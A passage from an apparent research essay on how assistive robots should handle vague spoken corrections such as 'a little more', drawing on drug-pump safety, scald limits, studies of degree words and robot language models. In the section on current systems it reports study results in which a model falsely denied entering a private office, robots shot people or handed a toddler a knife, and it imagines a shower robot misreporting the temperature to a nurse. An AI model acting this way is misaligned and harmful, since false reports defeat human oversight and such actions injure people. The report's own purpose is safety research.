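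The loop can fail even when nobody but the patient is known to have pressed the button. Fazio and Firestone describe a 69-year-old man who received a PCA pump after neck surgery. He was awake at 2:45 in the morning, and staff found him unresponsive at 4:05. He later died. Nurses had checked on him as often as their instructions required. He had several risk factors, including kidney disease and another sedating drug, and Fazio and Firestone argue that it would have been prudent to monitor his breathing continuously. They also advise staff to consider closer monitoring of patients who keep pressing during the lockout. A shower robot could do something similar. It should not act on requests made during the wait, but it should count them, because five in 12 seconds may mean that something other than the temperature is wrong.

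### Correcting a robot while it moves

People can apply the same loop to the movement of some robot arms. In 2017, Broad and colleagues published an early system that matched spoken corrections to a list of meanings its designers wrote in advance. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the list with a learned model called LILAC.

With LILAC, the user steers the arm with a joystick, and the words determine what the joystick does. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the arm through that task. If the book reaches the shelf at an angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", and the stick now tilts the gripper. The user controls how far it tilts, so the system never has to work out how much "a little bit" is.

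Twelve students tried LILAC on desk tasks such as opening a drawer by a small knob. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with a version that took no corrections or with an autonomous robot that had learned from the same demonstrations. The autonomous robot knocked over a cup it was supposed to pour from.

LILAC interprets each remark on its own, so it can't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". This is a weakness in a method that depends on undoing mistakes, although a user can push the joystick back. Some participants also used "tilt" from their own point of view and others from the robot's, so the first movement could go the wrong way.

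Newer systems drop the joystick, so the robot has to choose the size of each step. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes a robot that holds an aluminium frame while a person works on it. In simulation, it responded correctly to "Raise the left a bit higher" and "Move a little more to the left" by choosing from a set of candidate movements. On the real robot, the checking model sometimes triggered another attempt when the arm was already in the right place. A robot washing someone should let that person judge whether the arm is in the right place, because they can feel where the sponge is.

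A correction also has to take effect quickly. The robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) plans a short sequence of movements but executes only the first part before planning again. A separate correction channel, switched off in normal operation, can alter the movements that follow. If the robot executes a shorter part each time, its arm does less before a correction can change its course.

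*Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) saves time by letting a robot start before the speaker has finished. On a real arm with spoken instructions, this cut the average time for a task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. Starting early is harmless when the arm is only reaching towards a table, but a shower system that acts on "a little" could make the water hotter before the speaker says "cooler".

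Interruptions are harder for language models to interpret than fresh instructions. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, typed 484 instructions to a simulated household robot, some of them while it was in the middle of a task. They then measured how often two small models produced exactly the right sequence of actions, given ten similar examples:

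| When the instruction came | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| After a completed task | 74% | 71% |
| During a task that was going well | 50% | 50% |
| During a task, after a failed action | 42% | 30% |

The scoring was strict, and larger models would probably do better. Accuracy on interruptions of successful tasks rose from under 25% to 50% when the models could answer "continue" and let ordinary software fill in the rest of the plan, instead of writing out every remaining action. A shower robot has less to keep track of, but these results are a good reason to connect "stop" directly to the valve and the arm, so that it works even if the language model misinterprets everything else.

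Spoken corrections can change a robot's safety limits. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Santos and colleagues in which a person's remarks update the constraints the robot's controller must respect. This is useful for adding a limit, such as "keep away from my left shoulder", but it would be risky if "a little more" could raise the maximum temperature.

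### Limits that hold whatever the robot understood

A shower needs a safeguard against scalding that still works if the robot mishears, miscounts the delay or opens the wrong record. A thermostatic mixing valve provides this by blending hot and cold water to a set temperature, regardless of what anyone says. A limit written into a language model's instructions offers less protection, because the model still has to apply it correctly.

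The example's limit of 41 °C matches official British advice. CIPHE's *Burns and scalds*, from a professional body for plumbing and heating engineers, lists the health department's recommended maximums: 41 °C for a shower, 43 °C for a bath and 37 °C for infants. HSE's *Scalding and burning*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets 44 °C as the absolute limit when vulnerable people immerse their whole body. It also notes that the National Health Service requires electric showers to stay at or below 41 °C. Where vulnerable people can use a bath or shower and the risk of scalding is significant, HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* requires a mixing valve that stops water above 44 °C from coming out.

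Hospitals check the water as well as relying on the valve. Under NHS Lothian's *Safer Bathing, Showering and Surface Temperatures Policy* (2021), staff must measure the water temperature before they wash a patient and record the result. If the water is above 44 °C, they must turn it off and not bathe the patient. A robot should likewise have a thermometer separate from the valve's own, since a faulty valve may give a faulty reading.

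A limit restricts how bad a mistake can be but doesn't prevent it. In the table of the delayed shower, the person who wanted 39 °C got 41 °C, which the valve would have allowed. Most people would find that only unpleasant, but the resident who felt faint at 40 °C could fall, so she needs a lower limit of her own.

Drug pumps have soft limits, which produce a warning that a nurse can override, and hard limits, which block the setting. Fazio and Firestone recommend that hospitals review both. But a pump checks only the numbers that staff enter. Suppose a nurse enters a concentration of 1 mg of morphine per millilitre when the syringe holds 5 mg per millilitre. Each "1 mg" press then delivers 5 mg, and a maximum of 6 mg an hour becomes 30 mg, while the display shows that everything is within limits.

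For a robot arm, the equivalent limits are on force, pressure and speed. Force and pressure need separate limits because pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad contact, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains in an article on the new standard for industrial robots. A push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, produces a pressure of 0.4 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 50 square centimetres of sponge. The same push produces 40 newtons per square centimetre through the edge of a spoon with an area of half a square centimetre. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy in a collision.

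Cui and colleagues limited the torque, or turning force, of their robot arm to 40 newton-metres, a limit they call conservative. Half a metre from a joint, that still allows a push of up to 80 newtons, roughly the weight of 8 kg. This may be sensible for a robot that handles books, but it seems far too high for one that washes a face.

The main international standard for robots that help people in daily life is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. The draft of its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on collisions, physical contact with people, extreme temperatures, and autonomous decisions and actions. ISO lists the new edition as a final draft, and manufacturers are already preparing for it, judging by the testing firm Intertek's webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The standard is not intended to cover medical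 applications. A robot that washes people would probably fall under it, while one that also adjusted a morphine pump would need to meet medical device rules as well.

### Where small steps go wrong

Some actions, such as giving a mouthful of food or a dose of morphine, can't be undone. Patient-controlled analgesia shows that small steps can still work if each one is harmless and the total rises towards the right amount from below, because the patient can stop even though they can't go back. Small steps work less well for actions with no safe stopping point, such as lifting a person from bed to a wheelchair, because the robot can't pause halfway to ask whether to continue.

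The method also depends on a person who can feel the effect and say so. HSE's list of people at risk from hot water includes those with a sensory impairment and those who cannot react quickly enough to prevent injury, and NHS Lothian adds people who are unable to alert others. These people are the most likely to need a robot's help in the shower, but the robot can infer very little from their silence after a step. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, a review, similarly concludes that PCA pumps seem best suited to patients who are awake, cooperative and stable. For anyone who cannot feel or report the effect, the robot needs a lower limit and a carer who checks the skin.

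A subtler failure is changing the wrong quantity. Suppose the person wants a stronger flow and the robot adds a degree of heat. The flow has not changed, so they say "a little more" again. The robot infers that the first step was too small and adds another degree. After three requests, the water is at 41 °C. The 12-second wait doesn't prevent this, because the person has felt every step and still wants something else. They may eventually say "not hotter, more water", but someone who is confused or too polite to complain may not.

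Acting in small steps therefore determines how much the robot changes, but not which quantity it should change. The robot can reduce the risk of changing the wrong one by saying what it is changing as it acts ("a bit warmer"), and by asking "Warmer still, or more water?" if the person repeats the request. By then it has raised the temperature by only one degree, so a wrong guess has done little harm.

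Small steps are also tiring. Raising the water from 38 to 41 °C in half-degree steps, with a 12-second wait after each, takes six requests and 72 seconds every day. Cui and colleagues saw some participants abandon the main control and do most of the task through corrections, moving the arm along one axis at a time. They warn that this could make progress frustratingly slow in longer tasks. Someone who is short of breath or finds speech difficult may put up with cool water rather than make six requests.

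If the water instead warmed steadily until the person said "stop", the overshoot would be the rate of warming multiplied by the delay. At 0.1 °C a second and a delay of 12 seconds, the water would end up 1.2 °C hotter than when the person spoke, and a slow reaction would add to the overshoot. The robot could also search by halves. It would jump to 39.5 °C, the middle of the range, ask whether that was too hot or too cold, and halve the remaining range each time. This would need fewer requests, but it would make the water too hot about half the time. The method is better suited to a reading lamp, where overshooting does little harm.

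For the shower, it is probably better to base the first step on the person's record and keep later steps small. If a resident has settled at 40 °C on most mornings, the system could raise the temperature by 1.5 °C at the first request and by half a degree at the next. This saves two requests, and the first step still leaves the water below the resident's usual temperature.

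## Do people and machines mean the same amount by "a little"?

A command table that adds one degree for every "a little more" works for a resident who means about one degree by it. Contextual inference also depends on the designer and the resident meaning similar amounts, though less visibly. In the worked example, the designer specified that the phrase fits a rise of one or two degrees but not three, and all the later arithmetic depends on that. Both methods need the phrase to mean a fairly stable amount. A robot that asks depends less on this, because it can name an amount in its question. A robot that moves in small steps hardly depends on it at all, because it only has to know that "more" means up and the person can feel when the temperature is right.

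A formula from 1941 helps to pin down what "stable" means here. As Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, describe it, the psychologist Mosier split the meaning of a word into separate parts:

M = x + i + c

Here x is the part that stays constant across people and situations, i the part that varies with the individual, and c the part that varies with the context. A command table works well if i and c are small. If they are large, inference can still work if the robot can work out their values for this person and this shower. If they are large and unpredictable, the robot has to ask or move in small steps.

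### Same order, different sizes

Early research on such words was encouraging. Mosier had found that adverbs such as "very" push an adjective away from the neutral point of a scale. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, proposed that each adverb does this by a fixed factor:

rating = m × s + K

In this formula, s is the adjective's own position on the scale, m is the adverb's multiplier, and K corrects for where the scale puts its zero. Cliff asked people to rate combinations such as "extremely lovable" from unfavourable to favourable. According to Hersh and Caramazza, the formula predicted the ratings for 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives extremely accurately. The formula also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd, since "average" sits at about zero and multiplying it by anything leaves it there.

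The correction for zero would avoid the conflict between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying the distance from a neutral point gives the same temperature on both scales. Suppose a person finds 36 °C neutral and "a little more" multiplies the distance from neutral by 1.5. Water at 38 °C is two degrees above neutral, so it should rise to three degrees above, or 39 °C. In Fahrenheit, the distance grows from 3.6 to 5.4 degrees, giving 102.2 °F, which equals 39 °C. The robot would still have to learn what temperature this person finds neutral.

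However, Cliff measured how favourable a phrase sounds and did not ask participants to adjust anything, such as a tap. The close fit is also a little less impressive because an earlier memorandum, *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (Cliff, 1955), planned to use the law itself to decide which words belonged to the class it described. Later experiments have not always supported the multiplier.

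Hersh and Caramazza object that the formula gives each word a single point on the scale and treats any spread around it as noise. They see the range as part of the meaning. In their example, a mother tells her son he may take a few jelly beans, and she is content with the number he takes. If asked how many "a few" is, he might say three and she might say five, but the number he took falls within a range they both accept. When Hersh and Caramazza had people judge whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied to squares of different sizes, the group's answers shifted gradually from yes to no.

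A range is harmless if everybody has roughly the same one. Medicine provides the best evidence that people often don't, because doctors regularly describe risks in words and researchers have asked both sides for numbers. Wiles, Duffy and Neill (2020), in *The numerical translation of verbal probability expressions by patients and clinicians*, asked 290 patients and 57 clinicians what chance of a major complication around the time of surgery they understood by seven phrases:

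| Phrase | Patients' median | Middle half of patients | Clinicians' median | Middle half of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risk | 5% | 1–15% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal risk | 5% | 2–10% | 1% | 0–1% |
| Low risk | 10% | 3–10% | 1% | 0–2% |
| Standard risk | 20% | 10–40% | 1% | 1–5% |
| Moderate risk | 33% | 20–50% | 5% | 3–10% |
| High risk | 70% | 30–90% | 15% | 10–40% |
| Very high risk | 90% | 50–95% | 40% | 20–50% |

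Patients' and clinicians' median estimates put the phrases in the same order, apart from some ties, but the estimates themselves are very different. Clinicians put a "very high risk" at 40%, which is close to what patients call a moderate risk. No single conversion factor would reconcile the two groups, since the patients' figure is 20 times the clinicians' for "standard risk" but only about twice as high for "very high risk". Patients also disagreed with one another, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100% for every phrase.

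Other studies found much the same. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34 to 71%. The European Commission reserves "rare" on drug labels for side effects that occur in 0.01 to 0.1% of cases. Laypeople's pooled estimate was 10%, at least a hundred times as high. Setting an official size for "a little" could run into the same problem, because a definition doesn't help people who have never learned it.

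The amount a phrase stands for also depends on context. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, compared the European scale with the one the UN's climate panel uses. A 12% chance is "very common" on the first and "unlikely" on the second. They also asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons which expressions they used with patients. The surgeons gave 84, and 56 of those came from only one surgeon each. Laypeople took the ten most frequent expressions to mean higher risks than the surgeons did, and their interpretations varied more.

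If people agree only on the order of phrases like "a little" and "a lot", a robot can give more heat for "a lot", but it can't work out how many degrees either phrase should be. Suppose one resident means half a degree by "a touch", one degree by "a little" and 1.5 degrees by "a lot", while another means 1.5, 2 and 3 degrees. Spearman's rho, a standard measure of agreement in order that runs from −1 to 1, would be exactly 1 for these two people, even though the first means by "a lot" what the second means by "a touch". If the robot used the first resident's amounts for both, it would heat the room too little for the second. If it used the second's amounts, it would raise the temperature by twice as much as the first wanted when they asked for "a little".

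Each person seems to use these phrases fairly consistently. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) report that in the few earlier studies that could separate the sources of variation, each person gave much the same number to a phrase each time, while different people gave very different ones, so Mosier's i is large but steady. That favours a robot that learns what "a little" means to each resident over one that uses the same figure for the whole care home.

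People may agree better about warmth than about the risks in these medical studies, because they can feel an extra degree in the shower but not a 15% chance of a complication. In *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, Nouwen (2024) asked 61 Americans to imagine hearing "It's terribly warm today", or the same sentence with another adverb, on a spring day in New York, and to set a slider to the temperature they thought it was. He was testing a pattern in English that he calls the Goldilocks effect. Adverbs from negative words, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express a higher degree than those from positive words, such as "pretty" and "fairly", because people usually dislike extremes.

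Nouwen rescaled each person's answers before comparing them. That makes sense for studying the adverbs, but it removes the differences between people in the size of their answers, which are what a shower robot would most need. The sentence also describes how warm the day is, while someone who says "a little more" is asking for a change.

### Ten words and one language model

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured the amounts that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, attaches to degree modifiers. In an office-planning task, the model divided the time of an imaginary company's architects among three activities, using percentages that had to add up to 100. Tabach tested ten words, listed here roughly from weak to strong: "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat", "mildly", "moderately", "considerably", "substantially", "significantly", "drastically" and "dramatically".

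In one version, Tabach told the model only that architects should spend, for example, "slightly more time on innovation". In the other, Tabach also gave it the current share of time, set at ten levels from 0 to 89%. Each combination ran 30 times, with no memory between runs. Tabach repeated the whole set with the model's randomness setting at zero and at 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs, including 20 control runs with instructions to set exact percentages. The model set those percentages correctly, so it could follow numerical instructions.

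When the model was not given the current share, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run at the zero setting. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model read it as advice to be moderate. The stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70%. The output broadly followed Tabach's ranking (Spearman's rho = 0.845) but missed its finer distinctions.

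The 50% figure for "slightly more" is odd because the model, not knowing the current share, chose a level instead of an increase. If the architects had already been spending 60% of their time on innovation, 50% would have reduced it. A shower robot with no temperature reading could make the same mistake by setting the water to 39 °C for someone already standing under water at 40 °C. However, Tabach did not test a plain request for "more", so 50% may be the model's response to any request for an increase.

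#### How much the starting level explains

When the model did know the current share, the starting level explained about ten times as much of the variation in its output as the word did. Tabach measured this with epsilon squared, the proportion of variation in the ranked results that one factor accounts for. It was 0.782 for the starting level and 0.079 for the word.

Part of this ratio is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence against a fixed vocabulary than it appears. The outcome seems to be the new share of time, and any increase from 75% has to end up above 75%, whatever the word. If a model always added 5 points for "slightly" and 15 for "drastically", starting levels of 0, 25, 50 and 75% would become 5 or 15%, 30 or 40%, 55 or 65%, and 80 or 90%. By the same statistic, the starting level would explain 95% of the variation and the word 5%, a ratio of 20 to 1, even though the words never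 change their meaning.

The size of the changes is better evidence. When architects started at 0 or 5%, they ended about 40 points higher with the stronger words than with the weaker ones. The gap shrank to 5 points at a start of 50% and to zero at 75%, where all ten words gave a median of 80%. Tabach also split the data by starting level, choosing the dividing line after seeing the results. At starts up to 25%, the word explained 65% of the variation and the starting level about 13%. From 32 to 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the starting level 88%, so the overall ratio of ten to one averages two opposite patterns.

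In Tabach's data, context changed how far apart the words were. Mosier's formula can't describe this, because it adds the same context effect to every word.

At a start of 89%, the model often did nothing. It replied in words, usually pointing out that the shares had to add up to 100%, and left the setting alone. Whether it acted depended almost entirely on the word:

| Word | Runs out of 30 in which the model changed nothing |
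|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | 0 for each |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 for each |
| Dramatically | 29 |
| Drastically | 2 |

The model nearly always acted on "drastically" and almost never on "dramatically", though most people would struggle to say how the two words differ. With "drastically", it typically raised the share to about 91%. Tabach suggests that it took the word to mean "as much as possible", a request it could still satisfy near the limit.

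More randomness did not restore the lost distinctions. At the 0.7 setting, the ten words gave six different medians instead of five, rho was 0.834, and the model did nothing in 103 of the 300 runs at 89%, down from 121. The model also tended to answer round starting levels with round numbers and uneven levels with uneven ones, though Tabach noticed this by eye and did not test it. If the pattern is real, the same water could get a different increase depending on whether the robot reads 38 °C or 100.4 °F.

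Tabach's study is careful but narrow. Tabach tested one model on one invented office task and asked only for increases. The words tested did not include "a little", and the ranking was Tabach's own, since only three of the ten words came directly from the standard grammar that inspired it. Most importantly, Tabach did not compare the model with people. Many English speakers might also give "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" the same number. Tabach plans to test the same words on people. The results show that the model's vocabulary is coarse, but until someone runs that test, we can't tell whether it is coarser than a person's.

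### "A little faster" at the table

In *VoicePilot*, Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) tested degree modifiers on a robot that feeds people. They connected Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a spoon on a small arm, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early language model from OpenAI. The model turned spoken requests into short programs that moved the spoon and set its speed.

At first, the model could set any rotation speed from 0 to 80 degrees a second. When someone said "move a little faster", it sometimes added 5 degrees a second and sometimes 20. Users often didn't notice the small increases, and the large ones confused them. A fourfold difference in the same robot's response to the same phrase is too large for a fixed vocabulary, or for a user trying to learn what the robot will do.

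Padmanabha and colleagues replaced the range with a scale from 0 to 5, starting at 2, and ordinary software converted the result back into a speed. Each step is 16 degrees a second, so going from 2 to 3 raises the arm's speed by half, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by only a quarter. Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, a demonstration of the same system, that the scale gave more consistent changes, closer to what users expected. This was mostly because the language model had fewer choices, which makes the robot more like a command table. The drawback is that "a tiny bit faster" can hardly produce a change smaller than a full step.

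The revised robot then fed 11 adults without disabilities, aged 72 to 91, at an independent living facility near Pittsburgh. When asked to have the robot feed them a scoop quickly, six succeeded with their first command, including one who said "Feed me the yogurt a little faster". All but one succeeded within three attempts.

A command counted as successful if the participant said yes when asked whether the robot had adequately done the task. This is an unreliable measure of speed. Some participants thought nothing had changed when the robot had executed the right program, and others noticed a change that the program didn't contain, as some users of BRIDGE did. The transcripts of two of the six successful first commands don't mention speed, although the system sometimes missed the beginning of what people said.

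Six participants also had trouble changing the size of the scoop, mainly because the robot could not sense how much food was left, rather than because it misunderstood them. The language model could choose a deep scoop or a shallow one. "Bigger" always produced the same movement, which brings up a heaped spoonful from a full bowl and much less from one that is nearly empty. A shower robot would have the same problem if it opened the valve by a fixed amount while the building's water pressure rose and fell. It would need to measure the flow as well as understand the request.

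Padmanabha and colleagues conclude that the meaning of modifiers varies from person to person and that a robot should adjust to what each user expects. This fits the research on risk words, though 11 people with a few commands each is too little data to show how much users differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and newer models may well choose speeds more consistently.

### Should "a little" shrink near the limit?

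Much of the dependence on the starting level seems sensible. Tabach points out that a system near its capacity shouldn't respond the same way as one with plenty of room, and the household robot that Muthugala and colleagues built also used a shorter distance for "a little" where space was tight. A careful human helper would turn the tap less if the water were at 40.5 °C than if it were at 38 °C.

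But a system can take account of headroom without losing the difference between words. Suppose "slightly" uses up a tenth of the remaining room and "drastically" half of it:

| Starting share | "Slightly" adds | "Drastically" adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 89% | 1.1 points | 5.5 points |

The changes shrink near the limit, but "drastically" still gets five times as much as "slightly". Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave every word the same median at 75%, although the limit was still 25 points away and did not force it to. Deliberately choosing a strong word would have made no difference to the result.

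The behaviour at 89% would be worse in a bathroom. Suppose the water is at 40.7 °C, with about a tenth of the headroom left. A resident asks for "slightly warmer" water and gets a small increase. They are still cold, so they ask for "considerably warmer" water, and the robot does nothing. A capped step, like the one suggested for the command table, would at least give them the last 0.3 degrees.

It also matters whether the amount meant by "a little" shrinks because the water is already hot, which the person can feel, or because a hidden limit is near. Tabach's experiment can't separate these two causes, because a higher starting share always leaves less room below 100%.

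### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would give people and models the same bodily tasks, such as warming a shower, filling a spoon or wiping a forearm. Each person would respond to each phrase several times, from different starting levels and in both directions, since "a little cooler" may not mean the same size of change as "a little warmer". To separate the effect of the current temperature from the effect of how much warmer the water can get, researchers could keep the water at 38 °C and change only the upper limit, always within a safe range.

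In some trials, people should turn a tap to show what they mean by "a little", because many don't know what a one-degree change feels like. In others, the equipment would make the change and they would say whether it was a little, too much or nothing. Some of these trials should contain no change, to measure how often people report a change that didn't happen. The participants should include people who need help with washing and eating, some with reduced feeling in the skin.

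Testing five phrases at four starting levels, in two directions, with five repetitions each, would take 200 trials per person for one task, or more than three hours at a minute per trial. Researchers would have to spread the trials over several days, which would also help because what a person means by "a little" may change from day to day.

Researchers should then give the models the same requests and test whether their choices fall within the range that a particular person accepts. Matching the average is not enough, because people may differ widely. If half of the residents mean half a degree by "a little" and the other half mean two degrees, a model that adds 1.25 degrees matches the average but may suit nobody.

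The repetitions matter most because they separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person. If everyone turned the tap by roughly one degree, a command table would be enough. If people differed from one another but were each fairly consistent, the robot should learn each resident's usual amount. If one resident's "a little" varied as much from day to day as it does between residents, old records would be nearly useless for setting the amount, and it would be better for the robot to add half a degree and wait.

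## Do current systems notice what an instruction depends on?

The right response to "a little more" depends on what is happening in the bathroom, even if the robot knows exactly how much the resident means by "a little". Making the water a degree warmer is fine while the spray is on the person's back. It does nothing for them if the spray has slipped onto the wall, and it could be dangerous if they have gone pale and are sliding off the seat. Inferring the meaning from context is therefore safe only if the robot detects the facts that matter and recognises when one is missing. A robot that asks for clarification must also recognise when it lacks a fact, because otherwise it has no reason to ask.

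People who favour inference can reply that language models already take such facts into account. Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusted its answers when Tabach typed the starting level into the prompt. But a robot in a bathroom gets no written description of the scene, so it has to notice the pale face itself, using a camera, a few sensors and the words it heard.

### The same models in text and in a robot

The most direct evidence comes from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. It tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved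 much worse. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates, so the results do not show that a household robot would hand a child a knife 30% of the time. The gap between the text and robot results is more informative because both tests used the same models and situations. A developer who tests only in text will probably overestimate how safe the robot is.

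Some of that gap may arise because written scenarios draw attention to the relevant facts. A written scenario about a toddler has to mention the toddler, and a reader assumes that a fact in a short paragraph is there for a reason. A camera image shows the toddler along with the chairs, the toys and the cat, without marking which one matters.

A model might bring the knife because it didn't detect the toddler, or because it detected the toddler and brought the knife anyway. Better perception would fix only the first problem. The written version of the test helps distinguish the two. If a model withholds the knife when it reads about a toddler, its priorities are presumably sound, and a failure in the simulation points to perception. Bhamidipaty and colleagues explain their results in broadly this way.

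One of their findings doesn't fit this explanation. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A shower robot that did the same might heat the water to 40 °C and tell the nurse it had stopped at 39 °C. False reports like these weaken every safeguard that relies on the robot's own account, which is another reason to take the figures from the valve.

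Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) found a plainer failure to care in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*. They told models only to deliver a package, using a simulated robot that had a gun among its tools, and sent them a camera image at every step. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker, which some people would defend. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so evidently not every current model fails this way.

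Earlier models also failed written tests of this kind. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes safety tests in which models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared losing them to having a leg broken. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but the difficulty seems to be moving from judgment towards perception in the newest models.

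### "The heated one"

Sometimes the person gave the missing fact a minute earlier. In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) tested whether robot planners can follow phrases such as "the heated one", when the listener has to work out that this means the potato. In their example, the planner goes for a plate. They call such phrases vague, but "ambiguous" is closer.

The researchers began with simple jobs in a simulated home, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. They kept only jobs that one planner, the small language model LLaMA 3.1-8B with a planning method called SayCan, could complete from the original instruction. Another model then rewrote each instruction in more natural language and added a conversation leading up to it. The researchers varied how openly the person named the objects, using three levels. They also used three kinds of conversation: a complete one, one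 with a misleading name (such as Mrs Rose in a home with a rose in it), and one that had a misleading name and left out relevant details. Combining these gave nine versions, with 2,700 examples in all.

Hints reduced the planners' success rates by 7.4% to 36.9%. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3.1-8B with SayCan when the conversation was complete.

| How the person refers to objects | Success | Failed to identify the object | Right object, faulty plan |
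|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| By name in the conversation, by hints in the instruction | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| By hints almost throughout | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% |

The extra failures occur because the models lose track of the object. They could often identify what "the heated one" meant when the researchers asked them directly, but they did not use this ability while planning.

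Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the instruction in plain terms before planning from it. This raised the success rate from 46.9% to 59.0% when the person named the objects, from 30.1% to 33.6% when the instruction contained hints, and from 22.1% to 29.3% when it used hints almost throughout. A shower robot could use the same method to turn "a little more" into "raise the water temperature slightly" before it chooses a valve setting. However, rewriting can hide the ambiguity in the original instruction. Once the first stage has written "temperature", nothing in the new instruction would prompt the second stage to ask whether the person meant the flow.

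The study also shows that context can hurt performance. Removing the conversation altogether raised success with named objects from 46.9% to 57.7%, but lowered success with hints in the instruction from 30.1% to 13.1%. The conversation helped when the planner needed it but was otherwise a distraction. A robot that consults its records of forty past showers before every response may have the same problem.

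Jiang and colleagues mostly tested small models from 2024, which worked from text without a camera. Today's best models would surely find the potato more often, but the results still matter for assistive robots, many of which have to run a small model on their own hardware.

### When the robot hardly needs the instruction

A robot can also appear to follow instructions while making little use of them. If every training scene contains one cup and one shelf, and every demonstration puts the cup on the shelf, the robot can get a perfect score while ignoring the instructions.

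Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with scene entropy, which is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who sees the scene but has not heard the instruction. With equal numbers of demonstrations per task, a scene that allows K tasks has an entropy of log₂ K. That is 0 bits for one task and 4 bits for 16. The average weights each scene by its share of the tasks. LIBERO, a popular set of robot tests, comes to 0.88 bits, less than the uncertainty of a coin toss. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six kinds of scene, four with 16 tasks each, one with seven and one with four:

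(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 ≈ 3.78 bits

The researchers trained nine robot models on these tasks and then changed the scenes or the instructions. They scored intent separately from execution, so a robot that reached for the right object and dropped it still got credit for intent. In the scenes about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1% on intent in familiar layouts, but only 45.5% when the researchers swapped the objects and kept the same instruction. Its predecessor, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero.

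These models do use the words in an instruction. π0.5's average intent score was 55.7% with normal instructions and 12.3% with blank ones. But the models seem to treat a sentence largely as a label for a memorised movement. A shower robot trained in one bathroom might learn that "a little more" means a quarter turn of the left-hand tap, which would fail in a bathroom with the taps the other way round.

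Better vision did not solve the problem. The part of π0.5 that processes images and language answered 3 of 20 questions about a scene correctly after training, while a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 19. Guo and colleagues attached the stronger model to a robot controller and trained the two together, but the combined system's intent score with swapped objects was 6.3%. Even when π0.5 answered a question about the scene correctly, it took the wrong action in about half of those attempts. A system can therefore fail to detect a fact, fail to treat it as relevant, or detect it without using it to choose an action.

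The instructions in RoboFollow are clear, so these failures occurred on easier instructions than "a little more". Training used only 50 demonstrations per task, and broader training may help. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions it had trained on and 6 of 40 with new ones.

### Noticing that something is missing

An older person asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this example in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* to introduce a test of abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. They first had 50 people watch videos of homes, filmed from a robot's point of view, and write 500 questions and answers. Of the questions, 32.4% lacked something a robot would need to answer them.

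Their test pairs 1,636 such questions with 1,636 answerable ones. The table shows how often people and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly declined.

| What the robot lacks | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
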